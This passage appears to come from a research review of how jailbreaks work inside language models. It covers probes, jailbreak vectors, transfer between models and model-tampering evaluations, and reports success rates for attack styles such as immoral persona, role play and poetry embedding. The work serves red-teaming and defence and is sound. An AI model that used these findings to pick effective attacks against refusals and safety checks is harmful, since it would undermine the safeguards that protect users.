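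Some of the held-out tests also had few successes to predict. The best method against the smallest Llama model succeeded on about 42 of 300 requests (14%), and the other methods succeeded less often.

The interventions are better evidence that the models use the features the probes detected. Kirch and colleagues shifted activations toward what a probe associated with success or failure, and compliance with 100 other harmful requests rose or fell accordingly. Non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. Those requests contained no jailbreak, so the experiment shows that the features affect compliance but doesn't show that any particular attack works by changing them.

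The probes also depend on the judge. Kirch and colleagues labeled the replies with the HarmBench classifier, which had trouble with replies written as stories when Eiras and colleagues tested it. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict them, including the mistaken ones.

### One mechanism or several

Ball and colleagues found more in common between attacks. They studied 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four chat models. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between the activations with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed 20 prompts of each type that had previously succeeded.

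The table shows the share of those prompts that still succeeded, averaged over all the types tested on a model.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral persona | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Meaningless text found by gradient search | 0% | 0% | 0% | not computed |
| Encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

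A vector from one type of jailbreak blocked most other types, even when the prompts had nothing obvious in common. The random-vector control matters because noise alone stopped about a third of the attacks, sometimes by making the reply incoherent.

These results are compatible with those of Kirch and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones. Attacks may begin in different ways but all have to prevent the same refusal. Subtracting a jailbreak vector could therefore block them by making the model refuse more often. Testing the same vectors on harmless requests would help show whether they act specifically on jailbreaks.

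A tester also couldn't use a shared mechanism to tell which style works best. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the models' internal measure of harmfulness, but the size of the drop didn't predict the success rate. Placing the request among poetry tasks tended to cause one of the largest drops, yet it succeeded on only 30% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B. The immoral persona caused a smaller drop on that model and succeeded on 97%.

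*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines whether internal harmfulness scores can predict a jailbreak's success on a particular target. It finds that the scores "anti-rank" successful jailbreaks, meaning that attacks that work tend to score lower than those that fail. This makes sense if many attacks succeed by making a request register as less harmful. A tester who took a high score as a warning would expect the wrong attacks to succeed. Reversing the score might help, but not with attacks that leave the harmfulness signal intact and suppress only the refusal.

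More detailed analysis of the model's computation has not yet given a reliable predictor either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, published in July 2026, compared four internal metrics across 30 pairs of clean and attacked prompts. Only the metric for how much the attack rerouted the computation correlated with success (r = 0.46). With 30 pairs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.12 to 0.70, and the p-value rises from 0.010 to 0.04 after a simple correction for testing four metrics. All four attempts to intervene on selected features failed, so the evidence remains correlational.

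### Shared representations and transfer

The bandits' choices in Shukla and colleagues' study often transferred from one model to another, and internal similarity between the models may help explain why. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models.

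The similarity measure uses 10,000 harmless prompts, so that no attack could influence it. In each model, a prompt's neighbors are the 100 other prompts whose activations are closest to its own. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt-neighbor pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. If half of each prompt's neighbors were the same in both models, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

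Angell and colleagues then tested how well an attack's average score on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar ones. Similarity and prediction quality were more tightly related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Models from one family also share training data and safety methods, so similarity could partly be a proxy for those.

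One experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and jailbreaks transferred better, even though the training included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. But the models may have copied more than the internal representation, such as a general manner of answering. Training the same models to imitate an unrelated third model would be a useful control.

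When bandit algorithms attacking two closely related models choose the same style, this is weak evidence of a weakness specific to either model.

But good transfer doesn't prove that two models have the same weakness profile. The test pooled all 10,329 prompts, so it mixed differences between strategies with differences between requests. If attacks on some requests succeed easily on every model, an attack's score on one model will predict its success on another even when the two models rank the strategies differently. Running the test separately for each request would remove this effect.

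### Changes to weights and activations as predictors

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether altering a model can reveal its weaknesses to prompts nobody has tried. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. Five attacks changed only the input, and six changed the weights or activations. The researchers measured how much each attack raised a version's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

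The better of two forms of fine-tuning (further training) recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The researchers repeated the comparison with a private attack from AISI that most of them couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning therefore rarely underestimated what input attacks could achieve, though this isn't guaranteed to hold in every case.

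An estimate based on changing the model can be far too cautious when users can reach the model only through prompts. One version of Llama scored 26% before any attack, 28% after the best input attack and 66% after the best change to the model. The original Llama scored 70%. The input attacks alone would suggest that the knowledge was gone, but the weights evidently still held most of it. It is unknown whether any prompt could have recovered it.

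Internal tests also improved predictions of the best input attack's success, but only modestly. With four predictors, the correlation was 0.77 using other input attacks alone (59% of the variation explained) and 0.83 when the predictors could include changes to the model (69%).

In Che and colleagues' tests, three dimensions accounted for 89% of the variation in success across the 11 attacks. This result may not hold in general, because the 65 versions tested all came from one model, and 64 of them were successive stages of eight training methods. The attacks also differed mainly in their algorithms, not in styles such as role play or misspelling. The effects of tactics varied much more across the 39 models that Goel and colleagues tested. If the result did hold in general, a profile with ten attack styles would contain far fewer than ten independent facts.

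The evidence for jailbreaks is weaker. In a parallel experiment with nine models, three dimensions explained 96% of the variation. But nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways, and three dimensions would capture roughly 70% of the variation even in random numbers. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of input attacks and the success of attacks that change the model, which they attribute to the small sample. The success of attacks that change the model did correlate well with that of a separate multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs.

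### What internal evidence adds to a profile

People make four claims from weakness profiles, and internal evidence is most useful for the one about causes. There is good evidence that a feature matters if weakening it makes a model comply, strengthening it restores refusal, and random changes of the same size do much less.

Counting successes is a simpler way to identify the most effective style than examining the model's internals and, judging by Ball and colleagues' results, a more reliable one. Internal evidence is difficult to compare between two models because a shift of a given size in one model's activations has no fixed equivalent in the other's. Angell and colleagues' neighbor measure avoids that problem, but it measures resemblance rather than weakness. Che and colleagues' tests indicate the size of a weakness by putting a rough upper limit on what an attacker might recover. Neither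 that limit nor a shift in activations measures how likely the model is to fail under a given style.

Internal evidence depends less on any one attacker. A tester can compute a refusal direction from plain requests, without a list of attack styles or a model to write prompts in them. But the result depends on the analyst's choices, such as which token's activation to read. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the last token for one model and the fifth from the end for another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that an internal jailbreak detector's output may depend on its calibration data as well as on the prompt.

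Lack of access is a harder limit, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of most leading models. A developer who can inspect them still sees only part of the deployed system. For example, if a separate filter caused Fable 5's empty replies in Franco's study, the model's activations wouldn't show it. A direction that makes the model comply when tested without a filter might also have little effect on what users receive if a filter checks the output.

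Researchers also lack a full description of what goes on inside these models. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and toward nearer-term safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons, including the need to investigate misbehavior in current models and the concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata (2026) is more optimistic and argues, as a working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

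A tester may be able to explain a single failure with a well-controlled intervention, even without a complete account of the model's internals. But unless the account is complete, finding no internal sign of a weakness is poor evidence that the weakness is absent.

### Testing whether the two kinds of evidence agree

Suppose a bandit selects role play most often against some target, and a separate analysis finds that role play weakens the target's refusal signal more than any other style does. The bandit's selections could be due to early luck or to a judge that wrongly scores stories as real help, but neither would change the target's activations. Agreement between the two results would therefore make both explanations less likely.

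Agreement between the internal evidence and the attacker's statistics wouldn't rule out differences in the attacker's skill. If the attacker writes good role-play prompts but poor misspelled ones, the misspelled prompts may also affect the refusal signal less. The internal analysis should therefore use prompts from other writers, and any probe should be trained on labels from a different judge.

Agreement on a single target could also arise because role play works on most models. A better test would check whether attackers favor role play more on model X than on model Y when it weakens refusal more on X. With only ten styles, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would need several pairs of models.

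An even more informative test would be to counteract the internal change that role play causes and rerun the bandit from scratch. If that change was why the bandit favored role play, it should move to other styles, while a random change of the same size should have much less effect. If it kept choosing role play, either the analysis had found the wrong mechanism or the preference came from something other than the target, such as the judge.

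*Measuring the Wrong Thing* comes close to a direct test, but it compares internal scores with attack success on a specific target rather than with an attacker's choices. Kirch and colleagues, like Ball and colleagues, have success rates and activations for many attack types on the same models. Running an adaptive attacker that chooses among those attack types on those models would allow its choices to be compared with the activations.
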